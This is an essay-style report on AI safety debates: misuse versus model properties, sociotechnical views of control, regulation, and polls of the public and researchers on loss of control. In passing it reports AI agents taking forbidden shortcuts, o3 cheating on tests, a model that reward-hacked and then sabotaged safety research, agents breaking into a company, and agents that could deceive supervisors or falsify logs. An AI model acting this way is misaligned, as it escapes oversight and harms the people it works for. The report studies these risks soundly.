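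### Is safety a property of the model?

Developers commonly test a model, train it to refuse dangerous requests and then call it safe. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that this approach can't do much about misuse. (They use the word for malicious use and also for things like students cheating on homework.)

Phishing is their clearest example. A phishing email might tell an employee that a project is due and ask them to open a link. An honest colleague could send the same words. The email is malicious because of the page behind the link, which the model has no access to. A developer could only ensure that a model never wrote a phishing email by stopping it from writing any emails.

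Narayanan and Kapoor give two similar examples. Most of the questions a bioterrorist would ask are about ordinary laboratory work, so a model that could never help a bioterrorist would have to refuse all help with bioengineering. A propagandist can ask for an accurate summary of a news story and add misleading context afterwards.

Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put most defences where the attack arrives. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses stop phishing no matter who or what wrote the message. A company that hosts a model can also review an account's whole history, which makes a user's purpose easier to judge than a single request does. They allow a few exceptions, and think a model should refuse to make sexual images of children, for example, because these are harmful however they are used. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply, objects to blanket statements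 in either direction and holds that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it. The disagreement is small, since Narayanan and Kapoor don't say that training models to refuse is useless.

One part of the argument is weaker now than it was in 2024, when a chatbot usually handled only one piece of an attack. An agent that writes the phishing email, builds the fake login page and stores the passwords has the context the chatbot lacked, so it could refuse without also refusing legitimate marketing requests. But an attacker can still split the work between accounts or lie about its purpose.

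The argument only partly fits an agent that acts on its own. Narayanan and Kapoor say that it applies "less strongly" to accidents and reward hacking. The setting mattered in the hospital, where the agent needed its network connection to take the shortcut, but the agent did not lack information, since its instructions ruled the shortcut out. OpenAI's o3 also cheated in METR's tests even though it could tell that users wouldn't want this. A tendency to cheat can also carry over from one setting to another. MacDiarmid and colleagues' model cheated on programming tasks and then went on to sabotage safety research.

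In *Safety-III* (2026), Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer and a pioneer of the study of safety in complex systems, points out that a gun is equally reliable in an empty desert and a crowded mall, but is safe to fire only in the desert. She concludes that safety, unlike reliability, depends on context, which is very close to Narayanan and Kapoor's view. But a gun can't move itself, whereas an agent with network access might get from a safe setting to a dangerous one without anyone's help. Its operators therefore need to know how the model behaves as well as where they have put it.

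### Is control a purely technical problem?

If lawyers and economists handle social harms and engineers alone handle control, the work on control will lack expertise it needs. People supply the judgements that agents learn from, and people supervise the agents afterwards. Both jobs can go wrong in ways that engineering training doesn't cover.

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, begin with the human judgements used to teach a system what people value. One way to collect them is to ask people many questions about which of two actions is better. The answers vary with the wording of the question and with what people happen to know, and some reflect prejudice. A system trained on the answers learns all of this too.

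Irving and Askell examine a possible remedy called debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. In their example, a traveller asks where to go on holiday, and one system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The traveller might not have thought of either point but can follow the exchange and judge it.

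Whether debate works depends on the judge. Debate can produce better answers than a good judge would reach alone if that judge rewards honest arguments, but a prejudiced judge who rewards whatever confirms the prejudice will train systems to be good at confirming it. Irving and Askell suspect that debate helps when judges are above some threshold of ability and makes things worse when they are below it, but they call this only an intuition. To find out, they propose experiments in which people play the parts of the AI systems. Researchers can run these without waiting for better AI, but they need to know how to design them, so Irving and Askell look to fields such as experimental psychology, economics, political science and law.

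These social scientists would still be working on the engineers' problem of getting a system to learn what people want. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) question how engineers pose the problem. They compare real failures with the categories in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential 2016 paper that defined an accident as a harmful result that a system's designer did not intend.

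One of those categories is the danger of letting a system learn by trial and error, as companies do when they test self-driving cars on public roads. After the fatal Uber crash, American investigators found that managers could review their test drivers' behavior but rarely did. They gave the cause as the company's "inadequate safety culture". In a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, the driver could have overridden the car but did not react. The investigators named over-reliance on automation among the main causes and said the car did not check well enough whether the driver was engaged. Raji and Dobbe conclude that the main problem in both crashes was how people used the safety measures.

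A shutdown button for an agent can also pass every technical test and still fail because the person meant to press it has stopped paying attention.

Raji and Dobbe also object to the assumption that designers mean well. Netflix held a contest to improve its film recommendations, and a group of subscribers sued, saying the contest exposed their private viewing records. Netflix got the improvement it wanted, so a definition of "accident" that depends on the designer's intentions would not cover the harm to the subscribers.

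In system safety, Leveson's discipline, analysts treat machines, staff, managers and rules as one system and look for the states in which it could do harm. Leveson says many of the most effective improvements in aviation were social and organisational rather than changes to the aircraft. Dobbe, who wants AI developers to learn from this tradition, adds that a system can be safe even when some of its parts are unreliable. For example, weather forecasts are often wrong, but pilots receive fresh measurements during the flight and train for sudden changes.

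Conversely, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies Leveson's methods to AI, warns that a system could become hazardous even if every AI in it operates exactly as its developers trained it to. One reason is that an AI may act too quickly for a person's correction to arrive in time.

Carlucci and colleagues applied similar methods to an imaginary AI company, pieced together from public documents, whose staff use a coding agent. They found that a delay in monitoring can make a sound safeguard ineffective, and that ordinary variation in daily work can gradually weaken safeguards. They also found responsibilities that nobody outside the company could verify from published policies. A test of the model alone would not reveal these faults, though the study doesn't show that any particular company has them.

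System safety can borrow only so much from aviation. *Engineering a safer world* points out that an agent, unlike a wing, can act on the people and institutions that should be controlling it, for example by deceiving them or falsifying the logs they rely on. The essay therefore treats loss of control partly as a security problem, in which the defenders have to plan for an opponent.

Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, take the criticism furthest. They call the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and say that only a sociotechnical approach, one that studies technology together with the people and institutions around it, can truly limit the dangers of advanced AI. The crash investigations and Irving and Askell's argument support the claim that technical work is not enough. Technical work is still necessary, though, because better management can limit what a misaligned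 model can do but won't change what the model has learned. Some safety researchers have accepted much of the criticism. David Krueger, for example, co-wrote both ARCHES and *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini would not divide the field at all. They define AI safety as all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They argue that defining it by future catastrophes would be arbitrary, because most technical safety research uses present models and has no special connection with catastrophe. For example, a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training data contained them. They also reject the idea that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, since that would leave out theoretical work on instrumental convergence and some work on governance. They think AI companies should not have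 separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that research priorities should depend on how much harm each project could be expected to prevent.

That last test is hard to apply because a funder can count the families that a benefits system has wrongly accused but has nothing similar to count for loss of control. A merged team would therefore still have the old disagreement. Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect that work on catastrophic harms would not rank higher, while many people who do that work would expect it to.

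Merging the teams also wouldn't give their members each other's skills, and there are different kinds of sociotechnical knowledge. An investigator who understands why supervisors stop watching a screen may not know when a police search is lawful.

### How institutions repeat the division

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute continued to support research on control, and in July 2025 it announced the Alignment Project, which funds work on keeping advanced AI systems under control. Britain therefore treats both malicious use and loss of control as security problems, and leaves discrimination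 to other bodies.

The European Union's AI Act covers high-risk uses and general-purpose models in separate parts. High-risk uses include sorting job applications and deciding who is eligible for public benefits, so the Dutch model would probably count as one. Organisations that build or run such systems will have duties concerning data quality, documentation and human oversight. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", and a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to examine four risks in particular: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They must also consider risks to fundamental rights, so the separation is not complete.

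While the code was still a draft, Dobbe complained that its organisers had assigned technical and non-technical measures to different working groups. From a system-safety perspective, separating them is a mistake because accidents often come from how the two interact.

The two sets of rules now also take effect at different times. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that a new law has moved the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. People misjudged by a hiring or benefits system still have data protection and discrimination law, which the Dutch authorities used, but they must wait for the AI Act's specific safeguards.

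AI companies divide this work between two kinds of document. A usage policy lists what customers may not do with a company's products, and the company can close the accounts of those who break it. A safety framework, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework or Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, describes which dangerous abilities the company will test for and how it will respond if it finds them. Some abilities, such as persuasion, could go in either. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025 and said it would deal with the risk by other means, including restrictions on political campaigning. But persuasive ability could help an agent talk its way past a supervisor as well as help a campaigner mislead voters. The boundary may move again. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that the company planned new rules after the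 break-in.

Neither kind of document covers job loss, because a customer who replaces staff with an agent is using the product much as the company intended.

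## Which worries the public more, people using AI or AI acting on its own?

Laws and company policies often treat the two worries separately, but pollsters usually ask about AI as a whole. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of American adults released on 30 September, instead asked them to choose between the two. It found that 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents harming it. Another 2% volunteered that there would be no harm to humanity, and 12% gave no opinion.

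Quinnipiac interviewed 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*. The margin of error for the gap between two answers is larger, roughly 6 points here, but the gap is 19 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

In the same poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Since 52% and 73% add up to 125%, at least 25% of adults must have given both answers. So nearly half of the people who chose human users, and possibly many more, were also concerned about human survival. But the survival question didn't specify a cause, and malicious use could be one, so the 73% doesn't measure how many people worry about loss of control.

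The choice also leaves out most social harm. People "using AI to harm humanity" sounds like malicious use, so someone who expects to lose a job to a lawful AI agent has no obvious answer. In a different poll, described in Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026), voters leaned towards worrying more about AI disrupting the economy than about AI falling out of human control. Loss of control came second in both polls, but neither compared malicious use with economic disruption, so we can't rank those two.

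CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the same order as Quinnipiac, based on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others.

### Why the size of the gap depends on the question

Suppose everyone in a town rates their worry about malicious use of AI at 9 out of 10 and their worry about AI acting on its own at 8. If a pollster asks about each separately and counts any score above 5 as concern, 100% will be concerned about both. If the pollster instead asks which worries them more, 100% will choose malicious use. Both results are accurate, but separate ratings can hide which worry is greater when they are used to count how many people are concerned, and a forced choice doesn't show how much greater it is.

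The two concerns can even tie when people rate each one separately. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) summarises a poll of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. About eight in ten said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. This is compatible with the finding that voters leaned towards the economy, because AP-NORC's respondents didn't have to choose between the two priorities.

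Where a pollster sets the threshold for counting people as worried matters just as much. In Politico's poll of 2,064 adults on 13–15 September, 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk of it and 26% a moderate risk, according to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). Together these groups make up 63%, which allowed The Express Tribune to run the headline *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). An editor could also have used the same poll to report that only 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

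In an October ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 33% called human extinction a "high risk" of AI's growth, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported for the magazine The Argument that in late May and early June, 27% of 3,008 registered voters had called extinction from AI likely.

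| Poll (2026) | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| Politico, September (The Blaze) | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| Politico, September (The Blaze) | At least a significant risk | 37% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October (The Pulse of NH) | A high risk of human extinction | 33% |
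| The Argument, May–June (Jain) | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Politico, September (The Blaze) | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% |

Most of the spread between polls comes from how strong an answer has to be to count. Politico and ABC used about equally strong wording and got similar results, 37% and 33%.

The ABC poll also covers more familiar harms, and far more people rated these a high risk: 73% for AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% for the loss of many jobs, 62% for people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, and 54% for greater economic inequality. "High risk" mixes how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, and people may use the term differently for hacking and for extinction, so these figures don't show that people worry about hacking twice as much. The hacking item also leaves open whether a criminal is directing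 the AI, so it could reflect worry about people using AI or about AI acting on its own.

Democrats and Republicans differ on some of these questions. In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction, and the gap on inequality was larger (66% and 36%). But in Politico's poll, 17% of both the left and the right thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, and AP-NORC found that similar shares of both parties wanted the government to prioritise human control. However, Republicans were less likely than Democrats to say AI was developing too quickly (54% against 76%).

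### What people mention when nobody names the risk

All of these figures measure prompted concern, which people express after the survey has named the risk. Unprompted concern is what they raise in their own words. In 2025, Pew asked people to explain their ratings of AI, and Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* sorts the answers by theme. It found that 57% of Americans rated the risks to society as high or very high. These were the most common main reasons they gave:

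| Main reason for rating the risks high | Share of those who did | Approximate share of all adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI erodes human abilities and connections | 27% | 15% |
| It damages accurate information | 18% | 10% |
| People may be unable to control it | 17% | 10% |
| People will use it for crime or other bad purposes | 11% | 6% |

The most common answer is a social harm that was not an option in either forced-choice question. One woman wrote that overcoming hardship builds character, and a schoolteacher worried that children would stop developing curiosity and critical thinking.

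Control also ranks above malicious use here, which seems to contradict Quinnipiac. But Pew counted people who mentioned false information separately from those who mentioned crime, and some of the false information group were probably thinking of someone spreading it on purpose. If even half the group were, malicious use would rank above control. The control category is also flawed, because it includes people who were thinking of slow regulation.

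Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), based on polling of more than 10,000 Americans between April and August 2025, also reports people's reasons in their own words. The main reasons for calling AI unsafe were that it produces inaccurate information, that bad actors can use it, and that it is not subject to enough control and regulation. Civiqs treats control and regulation as one reason.

People may also believe that a risk is serious without giving it much priority. In Jain's survey, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues. Since 25% thought extinction was likely and did not list AI, only about 2% thought it was likely and did list AI, or roughly a third of those who listed it. The figures are rounded and the group is small, but most people who make AI a top issue seem to do so for some reason other than expecting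 extinction.

Jain's title says that these voters "don't care", which is a stronger claim than the numbers support. Someone can expect a disaster and still treat rent as more urgent, particularly if they see nothing a politician could do about the disaster.

AI looks much more prominent in Chapman University's spring 2026 survey of fears. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that AI harming the political process ranked third, behind corrupt government officials and another world war, and AI hurting the economy ranked seventh. The survey measures how much each thing frightens people, whereas Jain's voters could pick only two issues, so AI had to displace something like prices or health care. Both AI fears in Chapman's top ten are about AI's effects on institutions. Fear of AI replacing people at work was in the top 25.

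### What "control" means to the person answering

People who worry about control of AI may be worried that a system will disobey, that governments won't regulate companies, or that officials and employers will let software make decisions a person should make. Polls often use the word "control" for all of these.

Pew's report illustrates its control category with a man in his sixties who wrote that society "will be too slow to regulate and control AI" and expected the technology to outpace policies and legislation. The same complaint could reasonably be made about the Dutch benefits model, which did not act against anyone's instructions. Other people in the category may well have been worried about AI that acts against instructions, so the 17% is an upper limit on how many gave loss of control, in the sense used here, as their main reason.

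AP-NORC's phrase "keeping AI under human control" is just as open to interpretation. The Associated Press story on the poll, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, mentions the risk that powerful models could evade human control. Ron Theusch, a truck driver quoted in the story, said his main concern was losing jobs, including his own, to self-driving trucks. He also mentioned the film *Terminator* and said there was nothing he could do to control where AI was going. If someone like him tells a pollster that human control is extremely important, the answer could reflect any of these thoughts.

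Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) found that fewer than one in ten people would let AI make the final decision on hiring, loans or parole without supervision. The survey polled 5,154 adults online in July, using quotas and weights instead of a random sample. People who want a human to decide could object even to a parole system that follows its instructions perfectly. In the ABC poll, 62% saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make decisions without AI, a related worry that is close to what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls passive loss of control.

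The Foundation for American Innovation uses the word "control" even more broadly. Its article covers AI falling out of human control, workers' control over their careers, and businesses' control over the AI they use. It reports that 86% of businesses want full ownership and control of their AI systems and data, which a business could get by negotiating a better contract.

The word "unintended" is similarly ambiguous. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% of Americans said that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes. Such outcomes could come from a laboratory using AI carelessly or from an AI agent disobeying its instructions.

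Quinnipiac's phrase "autonomous AI agents" and CBS News's description of models that "act on their own" are clearer than any of these, so the two polls are the best evidence of which worry is greater. But a respondent might call an agent autonomous when it is only following careless instructions, as the hospital's assistant was when it sent out the whole archive.

### Do people trust the companies?

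In Quinnipiac's September poll, 45% of Americans had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, another 29% did not have much, and 3% had a lot. When CBS News/YouGov (2026) surveyed 2,064 adults in May, 78% said AI companies were trying to give themselves more power.

This distrust is consistent with either worry, so we can't infer from it which is greater. Someone who fears what people will do with AI may count company leaders among those people, and someone who fears loss of control may doubt that the leaders would stop a profitable system in time.

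People may still take what the leaders say seriously. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026), a May survey with open-ended answers, showed people a statement by Elon Musk that AI is an existential risk and more dangerous than nuclear warheads. The warning made an impression on many, but most did not trust him to manage the risk.

Trust in politicians is little higher. AP-NORC found that 31% of adults approved of how President Trump was dealing with AI, and that 39% thought neither party could be trusted to do a good job. Still, 86% in Quinnipiac's poll wanted companies to have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. Such standards could cover both what customers do with a model and whether the model obeys, so people can support them without deciding which worries them more.

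### Did the incidents of July 2026 change people's minds?

Measuring whether the break-in at Hugging Face and the other incidents that came to light that month changed opinion requires asking the same question before and after them. Quinnipiac has asked several times whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* gives two earlier results, and the September poll adds a third.

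| Quinnipiac poll | More harm than good in day-to-day life |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 44% |
| March 2026 | 55% |
| September 2026 | 53% |

The big change came before the incidents, and the 2-point fall afterwards is well within the margin of error. But this question is a poor test of the incidents' effect, because a person could read about agents breaking into a company, become much more worried about loss of control, and still expect AI to be useful for writing emails. Quinnipiac gave no earlier figure for its question about humans versus agents, so its results don't show whether the balance between the two worries has shifted.

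Other measures of public concern have moved in different directions. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a rapid rise in concern, drawing on a poll of 18–21 September. The Foundation for American Innovation, writing in late July, said the share of people who feel worried by AI had fallen over three years to around four in ten. People can consider a risk more serious while feeling less worried day to day, and the two findings also cover different periods.

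Jain's 27% from early summer and ABC's 33% from October do not show that fear of extinction has grown, because Jain asked registered voters whether extinction was likely, while ABC asked adults whether the risk was high. Even a real rise would be hard to attribute to the incidents, because several heads of AI companies publicly called for a slower pace in September.

### Outside the United States

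All of these polls are American, and Americans are unusually worried about AI. In early 2025, Pew also asked people in 25 countries whether they were more concerned or more excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. In the median country, 34% were more concerned, 16% were more excited, and 42% felt both equally. About half of Americans were more concerned, compared with 16% of South Koreans. The question didn't separate people using AI from AI acting on its own, so it can't show whether people in other countries would divide as Americans did in Quinnipiac's poll.

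## Which worries AI researchers more?

AI researchers, like the American public, seem to worry more about social harms than about loss of control. When asked for their single greatest worry, far more of them describe something people do with AI than a system acting on its own. But when asked for a probability, about half put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10% or more. All but one of the surveys behind these statements took place before the incidents of July 2026.

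### The one thing that worries them most

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that asked researchers the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team, at University College London (UCL), ran the survey from 20 June to 22 July 2024 and published the results in March 2026. They emailed 99,516 randomly chosen people who had written recent AI preprints, which are papers posted online without waiting for peer review. Of these, 7,595 started the survey and 5,318 finished it, and the team used 4,260 responses. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started, while the responses used amount to about 4.3% of the invitations.

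The open question drew 3,718 answers. Software for grouping texts by topic proved unhelpful, so the researchers sorted the answers by hand into 51 overlapping categories, assigning each answer to up to three.

| Category | What it covers | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | People deliberately using AI for harm | 10.6% |
| Misuse | Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | False or misleading content | 8.8% |
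| Jobs | AI replacing workers | 7.1% |
| Bias | Unfair results from AI systems | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | Keeping AI in line with human values or under human control | 4.0% |
| Power concentration | A few organisations controlling AI | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | Advanced AI causing catastrophic or irreversible harm | 3.4% |

"Misuse" has a narrower meaning here than in the rest of this report, and seems close to careless use. But the answer that O'Donovan and colleagues quote to illustrate it is about a tool "in the wrong hands", which could easily mean a criminal's. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, says in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few respondents described a particular case. She found it hard to tell whether many of them meant intentional harm.

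The comparison between people's use of AI and AI acting on its own doesn't depend on that boundary. Nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. For AI acting on its own, the categories of existential risk and of alignment and control total at most 12%, even with three smaller categories added (advanced AI, loss of human agency, and unspecified fears about safety). Some of those answers have little to do with loss of control. One respondent in the alignment category worried about people making high-stakes decisions with AI without knowing whether it was aligned, which is partly a worry about carelessness.

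Respondents' worries varied with their expectations about future AI. About half (51%) agreed that AGI is inevitable, and 24% disagreed, but the survey didn't define the term, so they may have had quite different systems in mind. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment, though few in either group did (5% against 1%). They were also much less likely to name hype (2% against 10%).

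O’Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology", in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, and not as a potential superintelligence. The answers reasonably support the first claim but not the second, because a person can expect superintelligence and still worry more about who will own it.

### When the question asks for a probability

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the October 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. Everyone was asked about the long-run effects of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Each person was also asked one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random.

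| What respondents gave a probability for (2023) | Share who gave it at least 10% |
|---|---|
| Future AI leads to extinction or an equally severe and permanent loss of human power | 47% |
| People's inability to control advanced AI leads to such an outcome | 51% |
| Future AI leads to such an outcome within 100 years | 41% |
| Machines that outperform people at every task turn out extremely bad for humanity, for example through extinction | 38% |

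Only the second question is specifically about loss of control. The first would also cover a dictator who used AI to stay in power permanently, and it might cover a terrorist who used AI to engineer a virus. The common summary that half of researchers see a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity is wrong in two ways. It leaves out the possibility that humanity loses power but survives, and it implies that the AI itself would cause the extinction.

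The median answer to the second question was 10%, compared with 5% for the first, and both medians were unchanged from 2022. This is strange because losing control is one way the first outcome could happen, so it can't be more probable than the first outcome as a whole. Different people answered the two questions, and either answer might be sensible alone. Perhaps naming a cause makes the disaster easier to imagine. The answers are rough impressions, though, and a 5-point difference between the questions means little.

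AI Impacts ran the next survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the median answer to the first question had doubled to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. With the three extinction questions combined, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%. About 10% of the people invited replied. The researchers who ran the survey think it underrepresents employees of the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences it draws on.

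Respondents in both waves also rated how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next 30 years. The table gives the share who answered "substantial" or "extreme".

| Scenario | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information | 86% | 83% |
| AI systems manipulate public opinion on a large scale | 79% | 77% |
| Dangerous groups use AI to make powerful tools, such as viruses | 73% | 69–72% |
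| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% | 69–72% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% | 69–72% |
| Two scenarios about powerful AI with the wrong goals | Over 30% each | 46% and 43% |

In one of the last two scenarios, a powerful system whose goals are "not set right" causes a catastrophe, for instance by developing and using weapons. When Grace and colleagues ranked the 11 scenarios by their 2023 ratings, this one came seventh, just behind biased AI making injustice worse. In the other, which came tenth, systems with the wrong goals become very powerful and leave people with less say in decisions.

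Like the "high risk" answers in the ABC poll of the public, these ratings mix likelihood with severity. False information was already widespread in 2023, so it may rank first mostly because researchers were sure it would happen.

### How both results can be true

In the scenario ratings from the same AI Impacts surveys that produced the alarming probabilities, researchers were much more concerned about human uses of AI than about AI with the wrong goals. UCL's respondents answered similarly, which makes the two teams' results easier to reconcile. The results differ mainly because the teams asked different questions.

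Suppose a researcher is nearly certain that AI will fill the next election with forged videos, and thinks there is a 5% chance that it will eventually destroy humanity. If asked to name one worry, she would say forged videos. If every researcher shared her views, UCL would have found nobody whose main worry was existential risk, but AI Impacts would still have reported a median extinction probability of 5%.

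She could be making a mistake. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people averages out to 400 million deaths, so someone who ranked worries by expected deaths would put extinction above forged videos. But most people don't seem to choose their worries this way. She may also not quite believe her 5%, having given it only because a survey required a number.

This explanation works less well for the 26% who gave a chance of at least one in four in the 2024 wave. Someone who sincerely believed that seems unlikely to be more worried about hype. The two surveys were about five months apart, so changing opinions probably don't explain much of the difference. But the samples were different, and some respondents who gave high answers may have had in mind a loss of human power that they think of as political. AI Impacts didn't ask its respondents for their greatest worry, so nobody knows how many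 of that 26% would have named extinction.

### Did the survey's wording create the fear?

Critics think AI Impacts' figures overstate the concern among researchers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections to the 2023 survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them were written from the point of view of people who already expect doom, and that some required respondents to assume machines would one day outperform people at everything. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and regretted it. He objected to being asked about extinction without being told how it would happen.

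Others objected to the choice of respondents. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Some also distrusted the project's funding, part of which came from supporters of effective altruism, a movement that has campaigned on existential risk from AI.

Dietterich's point about the assumption is fair, but it doesn't explain the high figures. The question that required people to assume such machines would exist is last in the table of probabilities and had the lowest share, 38%. The three extinction questions didn't include the assumption and had higher shares. Van Erven's objection is stronger, because the answers did change when a question included a mechanism.

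Grace answered many of the criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, so worried researchers had little reason to reply more often than others. AI Impacts also paid people to take part, to attract those with no strong interest in the subject. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit because the questions on extinction annoyed them. Grace calculated that even if everyone who left early or skipped the question had been among the least worried, the median would still be 5%.

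Her best evidence is an estimate that campaigners can't have produced, because it comes from people with no stake in the debate. AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of machines smarter than people. Among those who answered "a little" or "very little", the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar outcome was again 5%.

This same result also supports Dietterich's doubt that most respondents carry out anything like a careful risk analysis, since people who say they have hardly considered the matter gave the same median as everyone else. Grace accepts that the forecasts are inconsistent and unreliable, but she values them because they disprove the frequent claim that nobody who works in AI was worried about extinction.

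Some evidence also suggests that the answer format greatly affects people's estimates. In an earlier study by another team, researchers first gave people examples of rare events, such as the one-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for the risk of extinction as "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower than those given in the usual format. Grace replies that, as far as she knows, this has happened only once, and that respondents who meant a tiny number would be more likely to enter 0% or 1% than 5%. Her argument seems right for the people who answered 10% or 25%, but the exact median remains in doubt.

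Other groups of experts have given lower estimates. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 forecasting study in which AI experts gave a median 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, gave 0.38%. One would expect lower answers because the study's question, unlike AI Impacts' main question, covered only extinction and set a deadline.

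O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for a probability at all, arguing that it treats them as if they had special access to the future and hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. Grace answers that policy already depends on guesses about the future, so it is better to have them in the open. She criticises the UCL survey for its 4% response rate, compared with 15% for her 2023 wave, and for reporting no effort to measure whether people who replied differ from those who didn't. She also mentions that the UCL team left out about 20% of completed surveys. The team says it used only responses from people who had ticked a consent box, which may explain the omission.

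We don't know what the majority who didn't reply to each survey think. But their views would have to differ greatly from the respondents' to reverse UCL's ranking, and Grace's checks make it unlikely that a few activists account for the concern her survey found.

### Is AI a tool or an agent?

Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers picture AI. In 2025 Severin Field published *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 AI experts. (P(doom) is slang for someone's estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe.) Field found that the experts' views clustered into two outlooks, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an uncontrollable agent.

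Someone with the first outlook will tend to look for danger in the people who use AI. One UCL respondent said, "I am not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself", but worried about armies and profit-hungry companies using far less clever AI. Someone with the second outlook can share all those worries and also worry about the AI itself.

In Field's survey, 78% of experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, a central step in the argument that AI could escape control. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas.

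Field takes this as a reason to explain the basic concepts better. That may help, but the survey can't show that learning the concepts makes people worried, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about them. In the AI Impacts survey, respondents who had thought a lot about machines smarter than people gave only somewhat higher probabilities of catastrophe than the rest. Some of the philosophers who know instrumental convergence best, such as Gallow, find the argument weak.

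The 2023 AI Impacts survey suggests that many researchers doubt that advanced AI will seek power, or haven't considered it. Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that at least some of the best AI systems of 2043 would have each of 11 traits. Taking actions to gain power was the only trait that the median respondent thought less likely than not.

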